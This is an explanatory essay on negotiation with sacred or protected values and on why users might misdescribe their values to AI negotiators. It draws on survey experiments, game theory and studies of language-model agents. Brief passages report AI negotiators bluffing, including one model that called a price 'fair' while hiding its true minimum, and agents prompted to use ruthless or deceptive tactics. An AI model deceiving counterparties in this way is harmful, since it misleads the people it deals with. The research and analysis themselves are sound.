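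Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, used survey experiments to test whether hawks have an advantage in pursuing peace, and found that they do. People had more confidence in a conciliatory policy when a hawk pursued it, presumably because a dove might have tried it regardless of what the rival was like. They were also more inclined to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. The advantage held whether or not the attempt succeeded. The experiments measured reactions to hypothetical leaders, so they show that a hawk can win support for peace more easily, but not whether hawks seek peace more often.

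The argument for electing a hawk as a bargaining tactic is weaker if he can sell a compromise at home. A foreign government that knows this has less reason to believe that domestic opposition would stop him from making concessions, although he may still be unwilling to make them. But moderate voters then have a reason to choose him besides getting better terms, because they may trust an agreement more if he signed it. Both motives could have influenced voters in Northern Ireland. The Democratic Unionists' leader, Ian Paisley, had spent decades opposing compromise with nationalists, but in May 2007 he became First Minister alongside Sinn Féin's Martin McGuinness, a former commander in the Irish Republican Army.

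## What changes when the fixed position is a moral value?

Most of the hardliners discussed so far wanted better terms. Other people refuse a deal because they think the thing being negotiated should not be for sale.

Psychologists have two overlapping terms for what such people are protecting. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance", which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods or trading it for them. People in their experiments responded with outrage to trades that put a money price on such values. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, use the term "protected values" for values that people resist trading for anything else, especially money. They suggest that these values are absolute rules about actions rather than judgements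 about outcomes.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) describe earlier findings that fit this suggestion. People with a protected value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing. They are also less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several.

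### Why no payment is enough

Suppose a deal gives someone an amount s of the thing she cares about and an amount m of money. An ordinary bargainer might value the deal at Ws + m, where W is what one unit of s is worth to her in money. She is better off giving up a unit of s for any payment above W. A higher W raises the payment she needs, but a large enough payment is still sufficient.

Someone who gives s absolute priority prefers the deal with more s, whatever the sums of money, and considers the money only if the two deals give her the same s. She therefore prefers (s, m) to (s − ε, m + M) for any loss ε, however small, and any payment M, however large, and no finite W produces this ranking for every ε and M.

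However, if she would lose even a little of s when talks fail, she would hand over all her money to prevent it, so the other side can charge her whatever she is able to pay. Absolute priority therefore protects her in a negotiation only if she keeps all of s when there is no deal.

Two sides with sacred values can still reach a deal if the values concern different things. Suppose two communities are dividing a valley that contains a burial ground, a spring and some farmland. The first will not sign any deal that gives up the burial ground, and the second will not sign any deal that gives up the spring. Each can have what it insists on, and they can bargain over the farmland. But if both insist on sole ownership of the burial ground, no deal is possible. Adding more farmland would not help, because neither would give up the burial ground for any amount of it.

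No deal would have left both communities better off by their own standards, so their failure to agree is not breakdown in the sense used so far. It would be breakdown if one community were only pretending to hold its position sacred, or had sent a representative who held sacred something the community itself would have traded.

### Offering money and offering recognition

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people react to offers of compromise on such values. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone opposed the compromises. Some also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify the trade. This group, whom Ginges and colleagues called moral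 absolutists, made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and around 80 per cent of the refugees.

A random third of each sample responded to a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful compromise. Another third saw the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest saw it with the other side also making a concession on one of its own sacred values. Each survey contained two such experiments, and the table shows one from each survey.

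| Sample | Compromise | Added benefit | Concession by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return and get a state in the West Bank and Gaza | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
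| Students | Palestinians get a state but give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The added benefit reduced anger and support for violence against the deal among people who were not absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. Resentment at being bought by an enemy does not fully explain the absolutists' reaction, since the money offered to the settlers would have come from the United States. Distaste for cash does not fully explain it either, because in some versions the benefit was a life free of war and terrorism.

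The concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three-quarters. Ginges and colleagues had designed these concessions to have no practical effect. In the settlers' deal, for example, Israel would already take in no refugees, so the Palestinians would be giving up a claim the deal already ruled out. The concessions also did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would be carried out.

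These were reactions to hypothetical treaties, and someone less angry about a treaty might still vote against it. But the two effects are opposite, so a general dislike of compromise cannot explain them. A negotiator who takes an absolutist's refusal as a request for more money and raises the offer is likely to make agreement harder.

Ginges and colleagues also quote interviews from June 2006 in which each side wanted a statement from the other first. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return if Israel first apologized for the events of 1948. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said Israel could deal once it felt Hamas had recognized Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod therefore reject the usual advice to leave sacred issues until last or to get around them with material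 incentives.

Showing emotion may help for similar reasons. In ordinary negotiations, visible sadness looks like weakness and invites the other side to exploit it. *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation* reports that this effect reverses when the issue is sacred.

### Standing on principle when one can afford to

Political bargaining shows some of the same stubbornness. *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* (Delton, DeScioli and Ryan, 2019) reports three experiments in which people bargained over political policies with money at stake. How extreme a person's position was and how far they saw the issue as a matter of right and wrong each independently predicted a tough strategy in all three. Whether the issue affected them personally made no difference, and how important they thought it was had inconsistent effects. The experiments measured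 these convictions rather than creating them, so some other difference between people with strong convictions and the rest may have made them bargain harder.

In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) tried to change how people thought about an issue. They had 212 business students negotiate in pairs over four groves. One student in each pair represented a logging company that had bought the right to fell the trees, and the other represented a Native American tribe that considered the land sacred. The students could bargain over the number of groves, the method of felling, and how many educational facilities the company would pay for. Before negotiating, some students were told to write as passionately as they could about the principles at stake, while the others just outlined their approach.

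Pairs who could not agree would go to court. In some pairs, both sides thought they had only a 25 per cent chance of losing, so walking away was fairly attractive. In the rest, both sides thought they had a 75 per cent chance of losing.

With strong alternatives, 21 per cent of the pairs who had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 4 per cent of the other pairs. The pairs who had written about principles also reached outcomes with a lower average total value and liked each other less. With weak alternatives, none of them failed to agree, compared with 8 per cent of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. These percentages represent very few negotiations, with about five failures against one with strong alternatives and none against two with weak ones.

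Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that some values are "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people uphold them when their alternatives to a deal are strong and trade them when those alternatives are weak. But a representative with a completely sincere, absolute concern for the groves could behave the same way. With a 75 per cent chance of losing in court, the tribe could expect to lose three of the four groves, so a representative who cared only about saving groves would gladly sign away two. With a 25 per cent chance, the expected loss is only one grove, so she would refuse to give up more than that. The company's expected gain from court would then be $1 million, exactly what it would earn by clear-cutting one grove, so no deal could leave both sides better off and the talks would deadlock.

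The results count against a strict rule of never agreeing to fell a sacred grove. Under the exercise's scoring system, a deal that spared every grove could be worth at most $4.8 million to the two sides together. Pairs who had written about principles and had weak alternatives averaged $5.48 million, which required felling at least two and a half groves on average. But the tribe's score sheet already assigned points to the groves, deducting 800 for each one clear-cut and adding 400 for each educational facility. The trade must have been easier for a business student using that sheet than it would be for a member of the tribe.

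### Conviction or pose?

According to Tenbrunsel and colleagues, when someone declares an issue sacred, it may really be non-negotiable, the claim may be a tactic for getting more, or the speaker may sincerely hold the value but give way under pressure. Baron and Leshner agree that negotiators often make such claims falsely as a ploy. The participants in their own experiments faced no opponent, so they had little reason to lie.

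In one experiment, Baron and Leshner asked 63 people whether various acts, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, could ever be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. They then asked some of them to try to imagine such a benefit. Among people asked to do this for half of the acts, the share of those acts they ruled out absolutely fell from 48 to 34 per cent, while the share for the other acts went from 46 to 47 per cent.

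Participants in another experiment were asked about a genetically engineered wheat that might kill people through allergic reactions or wipe out wild species. Some said they would accept the wheat only if there was no harm, or not even then. If a loss outweighs every benefit, then even a tiny chance of that loss should too, since any fraction of an infinite amount is infinite. But when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, these people approved the wheat 43 per cent of the time, compared with 7.5 per cent when the chance of harm was one in ten.

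Baron and Leshner acknowledge that people with protected values may have treated a one-in-ten-million chance of harm as zero. A further experiment therefore varied both the amount and the probability of harm, and these people responded to both. When two protected values conflicted, such as famine relief and medical care for the poor, people thought in about two-thirds of cases that sacrificing one for the other was not immoral.

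Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", but their first experiment only partly supports "weakly". People kept about seven in ten of the values they had to reconsider, even though a neutral researcher was asking the questions. A negotiating opponent who asked the same questions would meet more suspicion. A person who does give way may still want a very large benefit in return.

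Giving way under questioning is also poor evidence that the claim was insincere. Someone can sincerely say that nothing could justify felling a rainforest without having considered whether a cure for malaria would. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, found that people often accept a trade they would otherwise call outrageous if someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two important values. Waytz, in *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, gives the example that people are more willing to sell organs for transplant when told that it is the only way to save lives. These people object to a particular kind of exchange, and describing it differently can remove the objection when raising the price would not.

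### Why the claim is tempting, and hard to take back

A sacred value can make a bargainer's refusal to concede believable, much as a bet or an unreachable messenger does in Schelling's account. It needs no contract and involves no third party whom the other side could pay to release the bargainer. It may not need an audience either. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports that 30–40 per cent of people turned down an unfair share of money even though refusing left them with nothing and took nothing from the proposer. About as many refused when the proposer would not find out. Anger and moral disgust seem to commit people to refusing even when they gain nothing by it.

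A false claim that a position is sacred is also hard to expose. If someone says he cannot go below 70, the other side can test him by offering 65 and waiting. The equivalent test of a sacred claim is to offer money, but that enrages a sincere believer, and a pretender can safely reject the offer with the same show of anger. The other side may decide not to risk it. A principal without such convictions can get the same protection by sending a representative who sincerely holds them.

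A moral position causes difficulty when the principal wants to settle. A buyer who said that $16,000 was his limit can pay $17,000 and look like an ordinary haggler, but a leader who said that the land was sacred and then sells part of it looks like a traitor or a liar. *No Compromise* (Ryan, 2017) found in three studies that citizens with moralized attitudes oppose compromises, punish politicians who make them and give up material gains. A leader who wins such people's support by describing an issue in moral terms therefore makes it harder to concede later. He can no longer defend a concession by pointing to the money he got in return, because for these supporters the money makes it worse. He needs to say that he gave up one sacred thing for another, which is presumably part of why concessions on the other side's own values worked so well in the surveys by Ginges and colleagues.

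### Can the stakes be divided?

Political scientists call the burial-ground problem indivisibility. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, considered whether rational states might fight because they cannot divide what they are fighting over. He doubted that this explained much, because most disputes involve several issues and one side can compensate the other on a different one. States can also take turns or draw lots. When an issue really does allow no compromise, he thought the cause was usually domestic politics and similar pressures rather than the issue itself.

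With ordinary values, two sides can both prefer a lottery to fighting over something they can't divide. Suppose two states each value a holy site at 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever won. War is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, while tossing a coin for the site is worth 50. Each would accept any lottery that gave it at least a 30 per cent chance. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues on these grounds that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. The obstacle is that the loser of the toss gets nothing and could still expect 30 from fighting, so neither side can trust the other to accept the result.

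If both sides give the site absolute priority, lotteries become much less useful. Neither side will accept even a slightly lower chance of getting the site to avoid war, so each will accept only a lottery that gives it at least as good a chance as war would. If both sides think their chances in a war are even, only a fair coin toss satisfies both. If each is slightly optimistic and puts its own chance of winning at 51 per cent, no lottery does, however ruinous the war would be. Believers who follow a rule about actions might reject even a fair coin toss because they consider it a betrayal to gamble with the site.

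Sacred places are probably the hardest case. Ron Hassner (2003), in *To Halve and to Hold*, explains that believers think such a place loses its value if it is divided, that its boundaries are fixed, and that no other place can replace it. Because of this last belief, offering money or land elsewhere does not help.

The usual reply is that a claim to a holy place combines separable things, such as the right to pray there, control of the gates, formal sovereignty, and recognition that one's people belong there. For example, two peoples can both pray on a hill even though they cannot both have sole sovereignty over it. Shapiro, in *Negotiating the Sacred*, recommends separating the sacred parts of a dispute from the secular ones, working within the other side's view of what is sacred, and breaking the sacred parts into solvable problems.

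There is some evidence that the public would accept arrangements of this kind. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to evaluate 256 possible peace deals, and found 55 that both groups preferred to the status quo. Both groups' favourite deals included unrestricted access to holy sites for everyone, along with freedom of movement, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. But these results are for whole populations, and the absolutists on each side may still fight to stop a deal that both publics prefer on average.

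Stacie Goddard (2006), in *Uncommon Ground*, argues that territory can also become indivisible during bargaining. Politicians choose justifications for their claims strategically, but some justifications win over one group of supporters while alienating others, and can leave a politician unable to treat the other side's claim as legitimate. Her case is Ulster, which she thinks the two sides could once have divided. A leader who adopted such a claim as a tactic may end up answering to followers who sincerely believe it.

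## Why would people misdescribe their values to their own AI negotiator?

An AI negotiator is an AI system that makes and answers offers for a principal, and it has to rely on her description of what she wants. A false description will lead the software to pursue the wrong aims, but it can still benefit her in two ways. It can change how the other side behaves, as in the strategic delegation described so far, or it can make up for a fault or limit in the software itself.

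### Moving the other side

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who compete through learning software, such as advertisers who let a program bid for them. Each user enters some private information at the start. The programs then play the same game against each other many times, each adjusting to the others until it does about as well, on average, as any single fixed action would have done. In the games Kolumbus and Nisan analyse, average play settles at the equilibrium of the game the users described, which may differ from the one they are really in. The users are therefore playing a second game among themselves, in which each chooses only what to tell the software.

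In the market example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their combined output. Each unit really costs either firm 1/2 to produce. If the firms report costs of x1 and x2, the first firm's program ends up producing

(1 + x2 − 2x1)/3.

With honest reports, each firm produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If the first firm instead reports a cost of 3/8, its program raises output to 1/4. The second firm's program responds to the lower price by cutting its output to 1/8, and the first firm earns 1/32. The lie helps the first firm only because the second cuts its output. If the second still produced 1/6, the first would earn only 1/48.

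| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

The second firm can lie too. When both report 2/5, neither can gain by changing only its own report, and each earns 1/50, well below the 1/36 it would earn if both were honest. Kolumbus and Nisan compare this to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating but both do worse if both cheat. They prove that misreporting in such markets never raises the price. A firm with much lower costs than its rival can still sometimes gain by reporting a cost so low that the rival stops producing.

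The first firm's profit rises by an eighth, as it did for the owner who ordered her manager to overproduce. That order had to be public to work. The false report works even though the rival never sees it, because the rival's program repeatedly encounters the extra output and adjusts to it.

Both programs always serve their users' stated aims, but each chooses its best response to what its rival is already doing. Neither produces more now so that the other will produce less later. A user who understands how both programs learn can make this happen by understating her costs. She would still be tempted to do so if her program followed the costs she entered more faithfully.

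Manipulation can also leave both users better off. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, the first user plays top or bottom and the second plays left or right. If the second plays left, the first gets 1 from top and 2 from bottom. If the second plays right, she gets 3 from top and 4 from bottom. When she reports her payoffs honestly, her program always plays bottom, the other program learns to play left, and she gets 2. The other program will play right only if hers often plays top, so she tells her program that top and left together are worth an enormous sum. Her program then plays top about half the time, the other switches almost entirely to right, and she gets about 3.5.

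The second user then also has reason to lie, reporting that top and left together are worth nearly 4 to him instead of 3. The programs now play top and right almost every time, which gives the first user about 3 and the second about 4, more than either got when both were honest. The first user's lie works like a promise to play top if he plays right. She would gladly have made that promise, but a program that knew her true values would have broken it every time.

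In a third group of games, which resemble matching pennies (one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ), each user can gain by lying if the other is honest. If both lie as well as they can, each gets what they would have gotten if both had been honest.

None of these games models bargaining, because nobody makes or refuses an offer. A firm that overreaches still earns 1/50, but a negotiator who does so may lose the whole deal. Language models may also play differently from Kolumbus and Nisan's programs. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that in a similar market game, they tended to cooperate instead of settling at the equilibrium.

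The nearest evidence from bargaining concerns patience. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had language models negotiate supply contracts and varied the cost of delay stated in one side's instructions while keeping the true cost fixed. When delay really cost a tenth of the value per round, honesty was best on average for sellers with all nine models, but with five of them, buyers did better by claiming to be in more of a hurry than they were. When delay cost three-tenths, sellers did better with seven models by claiming to be more patient than they were. Users can therefore sometimes gain by seeming less tough than they are. However, both sides' models saw the stated figures, so the experiment tested public claims. Liang and Xu also picked the best setting after seeing the results, so the gains are probably larger than a user could count on.

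### Correcting the software

A user who isn't trying to gain an advantage over the other side may still misreport her values, because her AI would serve her badly if she reported them truthfully. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives the example of an email-writing AI with a built-in bias against humour. A user who slightly prefers a funny email to a professional one gets the professional one unless she greatly exaggerates how much she likes humour. If she exaggerates, she gets the funny email, but she would have preferred one that was fully professional and half as funny, which she did not know the AI could write.

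In the preprint *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) shows that, in general, the most a user can gain by misreporting her values is the difference between the value to her of the best action that any report could get the software to perform and the value to her of the action that an honest report produces. Dube calls this difference the software's within-range regret. The proof is short, because a report matters only through the action it leads to, so choosing a report amounts to choosing one of the actions the software could be led to perform. The result is close to true by definition, but it separates serving a user badly from giving her a reason to lie, two faults that are easy to confuse. Software that always does the same foolish thing has only the first fault, since no report would improve what it does.

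Suppose software bids for a user in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. She values the item at 200, and the one rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. Her best bid is 100, which wins a third of the time and earns her 33.3 on average. But a rule meant to prevent reckless bidding limits the software to 40 per cent of the value she reports. If she reports 200, it bids 80 and she earns 32 on average. If she reports 250, it bids 100. She can still get any bid she wants by changing the value she reports.

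This result assumes that the other side's software doesn't change, so it leaves out the gain in Kolumbus and Nisan's market, which came entirely from the rival's reaction. Under Dube's assumption, a user has no reason to lie to software that always picks the best available action for her. She may have a reason to lie even to that software once the other side can learn and adjust.

Dube also derives a limit on guardrails, meaning restrictions on what the software may do. A guardrail cannot have all three of these properties for a given user:

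- It binds, so that an honest report no longer produces her best action.
- It keeps honesty optimal, so that no other report would serve her better.
- It leaves her best action within reach of some report.

If her best action is still within reach and honesty is still optimal, then honesty must produce that action, and the guardrail does not bind. (The argument assumes that she has a single best action.) The bidder who values the item at 200 shows the possibilities:

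| Guardrail | Bid after an honest report | Can she still get a bid of 100? | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bid above 150 | 100 | Yes | No |
| Never bid above 40 | 40 | No | No |
| Never bid above 40% of the reported value | 80 | Yes, by reporting 250 | Yes |

Dube tested the idea on 25 language models from five providers, using the same kind of auction. Each model returned a bid, and a cap hidden from the model then cut the part of the bid above 40 by 60 per cent. For a client with a value of 200, a sensible bid of 100 became 64. She would have had to report a value of about 380 for the final bid to be 100. On every model, inflated reports earned more on average than honest ones.

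This result is weaker support than it seems, because 17 of the 25 models followed the same rule at every report, bidding half the reported value up to a cap of 300. Given that rule and cap, the gain from inflating the value follows arithmetically. The test does show that language models bid sensibly enough for the theory to apply to them, and that a false value changes their bids as predicted. It cannot show that any model's own safety training rewards lying, because Dube added the cap from outside. It also cannot show whether users would discover this strategy, because no people took part. Dube calls the setting stylized and leaves bargaining as an open problem.

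In a smaller but more informative comparison of five models, Dube replaced the hidden cap with a menu of permitted bids that included the best one. Four of the models chose that bid after an honest report, which removed the reason to lie, while GPT-4o chose a higher one. When Dube instead told the models the formula for the cap and let them account for it themselves, two got it right or nearly right. The other three miscalculated, and honest clients lost more than they had under the hidden cap. Whether clients have reason to be honest therefore depends on the software's competence as well as on whose interests it serves.

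### An instruction never to trade

Suppose a sister and brother are dividing their mother's estate through AI negotiators. The estate is 100 in cash and a piano, which is worth 20 to her and 30 to him, and neither gets anything until they agree. If both describe their wishes honestly and the negotiators split the gains evenly, he gets the piano and 35 in cash, and she gets the other 65 in cash. Each share is worth 65 to the person who receives it.

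She could instead tell her AI that the piano is sacred to her, so she must keep it and will not give up any of her half of the cash to get it. If her brother's AI concludes that this is final, his choice is between 50 and nothing. He takes the 50 and she ends up with 70. She gains 5 by lying and he loses 15. His loss is larger than her gain because the piano has gone to the person who values it less. If he has given his own AI the same instruction, no division satisfies both and each loses 65.

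In Kolumbus and Nisan's market, the other program had many rounds to learn. The sister's lie is riskier than the firm's because an estate is divided only once, so the brother's AI would have to judge from a few refusals and messages whether her position was real.

Now suppose that she doesn't want to mislead her brother. The piano is really worth 40 to her, but her AI favours agreement and counts sentimental value at half. If she reports 40, it will treat the piano as worth 20 and let her brother have it for 25. She can prevent this by reporting 80, or by saying that the piano is not for sale at any price. But if he offers 50, which she would be glad to accept, the second lie will lose her the sale. An AI told 80 will halve it to 40 and accept, while one told never to sell will refuse, because half of an unlimited value is still unlimited.

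Users may misdescribe their values to correct for real faults in the negotiator. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that language models' final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and not on how much each issue was worth to the two sides. A user who notices this might exaggerate an issue's importance, but software that neglects a weight of 40 may neglect a weight of 80 too. Forbidding any concession on the issue could then look like the only instruction that works.

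An AI can create this incentive just by respecting its user's ethics. Suppose it compromises on anything she calls a preference but holds firm on anything she calls a moral value. A user who merely wants the piano very much gets softer bargaining than she would like, but she can get harder bargaining by calling the piano sacred. In Dube's terms, the limit binds and her best action is still within reach, so honesty cannot be optimal. The designer could remove the limit by letting users order a hard line for any reason. Or the AI could refuse to hold a hard line for anyone, but this would fail users who sincerely hold the moral values they describe.

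### What the AI cannot tell

Three users might each tell their AI negotiator never to sell the piano. The first means it, the second wants better terms from her brother, and the third is compensating for an AI that gives in too easily. If the brother offers 50, the first user wants the AI to refuse, and the other two probably want it to accept. The AI can't tell from the instruction alone which user it represents.

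Even if an AI negotiator asks its user what she values, she has some reason to mislead it. She may fear that an AI that knows her real limit will concede too early or will not bluff for her. The second fear may be exaggerated, at least about prices. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gives an example in which a language model with a true minimum of $1.29 offered to sell at $1.95 and called this a "fair price". But an AI willing to call a price fair might still refuse to claim falsely that a piano is sacred.

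Asking harder questions conflicts with respecting the user's values. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support users' control over their own choices, deducts points when an assistant presses a user to abandon a stated value or steers her away from it with unrequested counterarguments. A neutral question about what she meant should not lose points. But asking how much money would change her mind is already an offer of the kind that offends people with sincere convictions.

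Even a frank user may not know how firm her values are, as Baron and Leshner found when they asked people to reconsider their absolute positions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes the dilemma this creates for AI assistants in general. An assistant that acts on whatever its user expresses may reinforce an impulse she would later reject, while one that tries to infer her "true" values may impose its own interpretation on her behaviour.

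A user who exaggerated can lose out if the AI obeys literally. The sister in the earlier example values the piano at 20 and has won it along with half the cash. If her brother now offered her 25 for it, accepting would leave her with 75 and him with 55, a gain of 5 each. Her AI would refuse because she prohibited that trade, and she may never hear of the offer unless the AI reports the proposals it rejects.

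She would do worse if the AI took "sacred" to mean that the piano has absolute priority over money. Since she gets no piano if the talks fail, her brother could then demand the entire 100 in cash, leaving her with only the piano, which is worth 20 to her.

She could avoid these losses by telling her AI to bring her any offer that seems too good to refuse. But if her brother's AI guesses this, it can hold out until her AI consults her. Schelling's representative who can telephone his principal has the same problem.

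## What has happened when AI negotiators were told to be tough?

An AI negotiator can be tough by sounding forceful, opening with a high demand, or refusing every deal below a certain figure. Most experiments mix at least two of these, which partly explains why aggressive instructions made no clear difference in one experiment and caused most negotiations to fail in another.

### What people ask for

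The earliest experiments predate language models. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents* (Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch, 2018) compared people who played bargaining games themselves with people who programmed software to play for them. Those who programmed software made fairer offers in both the ultimatum game and the impunity game. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gives up her own share but leaves the proposer's untouched, so fear of refusal cannot explain the fairer offers there.

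Programming also made people turn down more unfair offers and, in a fuller negotiation, made them less likely to reach agreement with an unfair counterpart. Deciding in advance how to respond made people fairer even when no software was involved, so the cause is probably planning ahead rather than the software. Two people who instruct their software this way should have little trouble settling with each other, though either might fail to reach a deal with a greedier opponent.

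In *Welcome to the Real World* (2018), Johnathan Mell, Gale Lucas and Gratch found that experience can change what people will let a representative do. People negotiated online for ten minutes with a program that had either a tough or a fair strategy and either a nice or a nasty manner. Those who had faced the tough strategy were more willing to let their own representative use deception, although the program had not deceived them. It is easier to endorse a tactic than to order it when money is at stake, but the result suggests that tough instructions could spread as people who meet a tough negotiator decide that they need one too.

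Recent users of language models have asked for both tough and friendly negotiators. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that many entrants in a 2025 competition for AI negotiators expected a ruthless bot to do best. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial in which the company's Claude models traded employees' belongings, one participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice rather than as a haggler. The employees had more reason to seem nice, because they would have to hand over the goods in person, whereas the entrants were competing against strangers for a prize.

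### Aggressive instructions among colleagues

Project Deal took place in Anthropic's San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employee volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they would buy or sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run counted. The agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

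Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those that sold went for about $6 more, but aggressive sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking prices, the difference in sale price shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which was also not a statistically significant difference.

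The reported p-values imply margins of error too wide to rule out an effect of toughness. The true effect for aggressive buyers could be anything from paying about $3 less to paying $4.50 more, in a market where half the items sold for $12 or less. For aggressive sellers, it could be anything from receiving slightly under $1 less to receiving about $2.65 more.

Correcting for asking prices also makes the result harder to interpret. If sellers who want to be tough start by asking for more, the correction removes some of what the study was trying to measure. But people with better things to sell would also ask for more, and because Anthropic did not assign instructions at random, the data cannot separate the two explanations. The result does suggest that telling an agent to haggle harder adds little once its principal has named a price. This fits the finding by Cosentino and colleagues that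 language models' agreements depend heavily on the opening offers.

The market was also not especially competitive or adversarial, as Anthropic acknowledges. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and were spending money the company had given them, and an agent that disliked one offer could look for another. An item may have gone unsold because nobody wanted it, so the sales figures do not measure how often negotiations broke down.

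The choice of model had a clearer effect than the instructions. In two of the runs, Anthropic randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, which suggests that a user who gets a poor deal may not know whether the cause was her instructions, the model or something else.

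Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested the effect of instructions again, with more control. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and an agent traded for them after a five-minute chat about their reading tastes. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected the outcomes more than the instructions did. The agents traded well with the information they had, but they knew rather little about their users' tastes. An agent ranked a pair of books in the same order as its user 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

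Anthropic found that instructions mattered little, but it notes that this result is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

### Forceful agents and failed talks

The competition that Walsh describes gives a better idea of what happens when strangers write instructions to win. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for 451 agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each of three exercises: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The two contracts covered several issues, so agents could trade a concession on one for a concession on another.

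A language model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth and on dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive or forceful and pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both.

Warm agents reached significantly more deals. Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in negotiations that ended in agreement, but more overall, because a slightly worse deal is worth more than none. Dominant agents got better terms when they made a deal, and in negotiations over price alone they claimed more on average, even counting the negotiations that ended without a deal.

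A tough agent can do better overall even if it closes fewer deals. Suppose it averages 60 per deal and a mild agent averages 50. The tough agent comes out ahead as long as it closes more than five-sixths as many deals. In the price negotiations, dominant agents seem to have closed enough deals to do so. Vaccaro and colleagues say that dominance also makes an impasse more likely, but they also report that it had no significant effect on outcomes other than value claimed, so the evidence that it causes impasses is weaker than the evidence that warmth helps. In their transcripts, dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal.

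MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it failed so often that it struggled to claim value even for itself. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above everything else and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value". It reached deals, did well out of them and left its counterparts satisfied. Both agents aimed to get as much as they could, so they differed largely in their manner.

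An agent with a firm limit could also do well. MIT Sloan reports that the overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared for each of its nearly 400 negotiations by working out its objectives, how much each issue mattered and the point at which it would walk away. Such an agent can be pleasant throughout and still refuse a deal below its threshold.

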